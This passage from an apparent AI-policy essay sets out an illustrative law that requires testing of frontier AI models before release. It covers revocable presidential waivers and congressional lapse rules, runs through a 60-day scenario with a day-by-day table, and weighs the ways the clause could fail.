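Political accountability works slowly, and a court ruling cannot undo a cyberattack. A drafter can partly address this by treating publication of a model's weights differently from access through the developer's servers, which the developer can cut off within minutes. Sexton proposes giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first and making decisions to block or release a model as reversible as possible. A waiver could likewise allow only revocable access.

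### A clause that combines the three designs

Lawmakers could ban the actions that nobody can reverse, impose a short delay on the rest and attach a public price to any exception. An illustrative clause might contain these rules:

1. No one, including a federal agency, may use a covered model except to test it until it has passed 10 days of core tests. No one can waive this rule.
2. No one may publish the model's weights until it has passed all 60 days of tests. No one can waive this rule either.
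3. After the core tests, the president may waive the remaining tests for named users on servers that can cut off their access. The president and the official who led the tests must sign and publish a statement of the results and of any conditions. The waiver takes effect 48 hours later.
4. A committee with an opposition majority receives all the intelligence behind the decision at once. A court may suspend the waiver if the president skipped a step or has no evidence.
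5. The waiver lapses after 21 days unless Congress extends it. The first extension in a year needs a simple majority, the second 60 percent, the third 70 percent and any later one 80 percent.
6. The government pays for damage that the model causes under a waiver. Anyone who knowingly uses an untested model in breach of these rules commits a crime, and employees who report a breach keep their jobs.

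In the 60-day scenario, with the rival expected to deploy on day 30, the clause would lead to the following sequence:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Testing begins, and the president receives the intelligence report |
| 10 | The model passes the core tests, and the president signs and publishes a waiver |
| 12 | Named agencies and operators of critical infrastructure start using the model |
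| 30 | The rival deploys its model, or fails to |
| 33 | The waiver lapses unless Congress has extended it |
| 60 | The tests end, and a model that has passed can go to the public |

The government gets 18 days to use the model before the rival's expected launch. Operators of power grids and banks, for example, could use it to find and repair flaws in their systems. The public waits the full 60 days, and companies lose sales in the meantime. Named military users can also have the model from day 12 if the president wants it for an attack on the rival, so the clause does not guarantee that the government will use its head start for defense.

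Under the 21-day limit, Congress decides after it has learned whether the forecast was right. Legislators can extend the waiver for the remaining 27 days of testing if the rival has launched a powerful model, or let it lapse by doing nothing if the rival has not. A missed date does not prove that the report was false, however, because the rival may be late.

Under a flat ban, the president would have to wait until day 60 or evade the law. A waiver that only imposed a 45-day wait would allow access 15 days after the rival's launch. A waiver that only required a public announcement would let the president release the weights on day 1. Under the combined clause, the fastest lawful access comes on day 12, a delay that amounts to a factor of about 1.08 at METR's measured pace of AI progress.

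The clause could fail in several ways. The core tests might miss the most dangerous flaw, or a named user might steal the weights. A president with a large majority in Congress could win every extension or get the whole law repealed. Government lawyers might also argue that Congress cannot stop the commander in chief from using a weapon.

The president could also secretly give the model to an agency on day 1. The clause makes this less tempting than a flat 60-day ban would, because secrecy would gain the president 11 days instead of 59. The officials who helped would also risk prosecution to get a model they could have had lawfully 11 days later.
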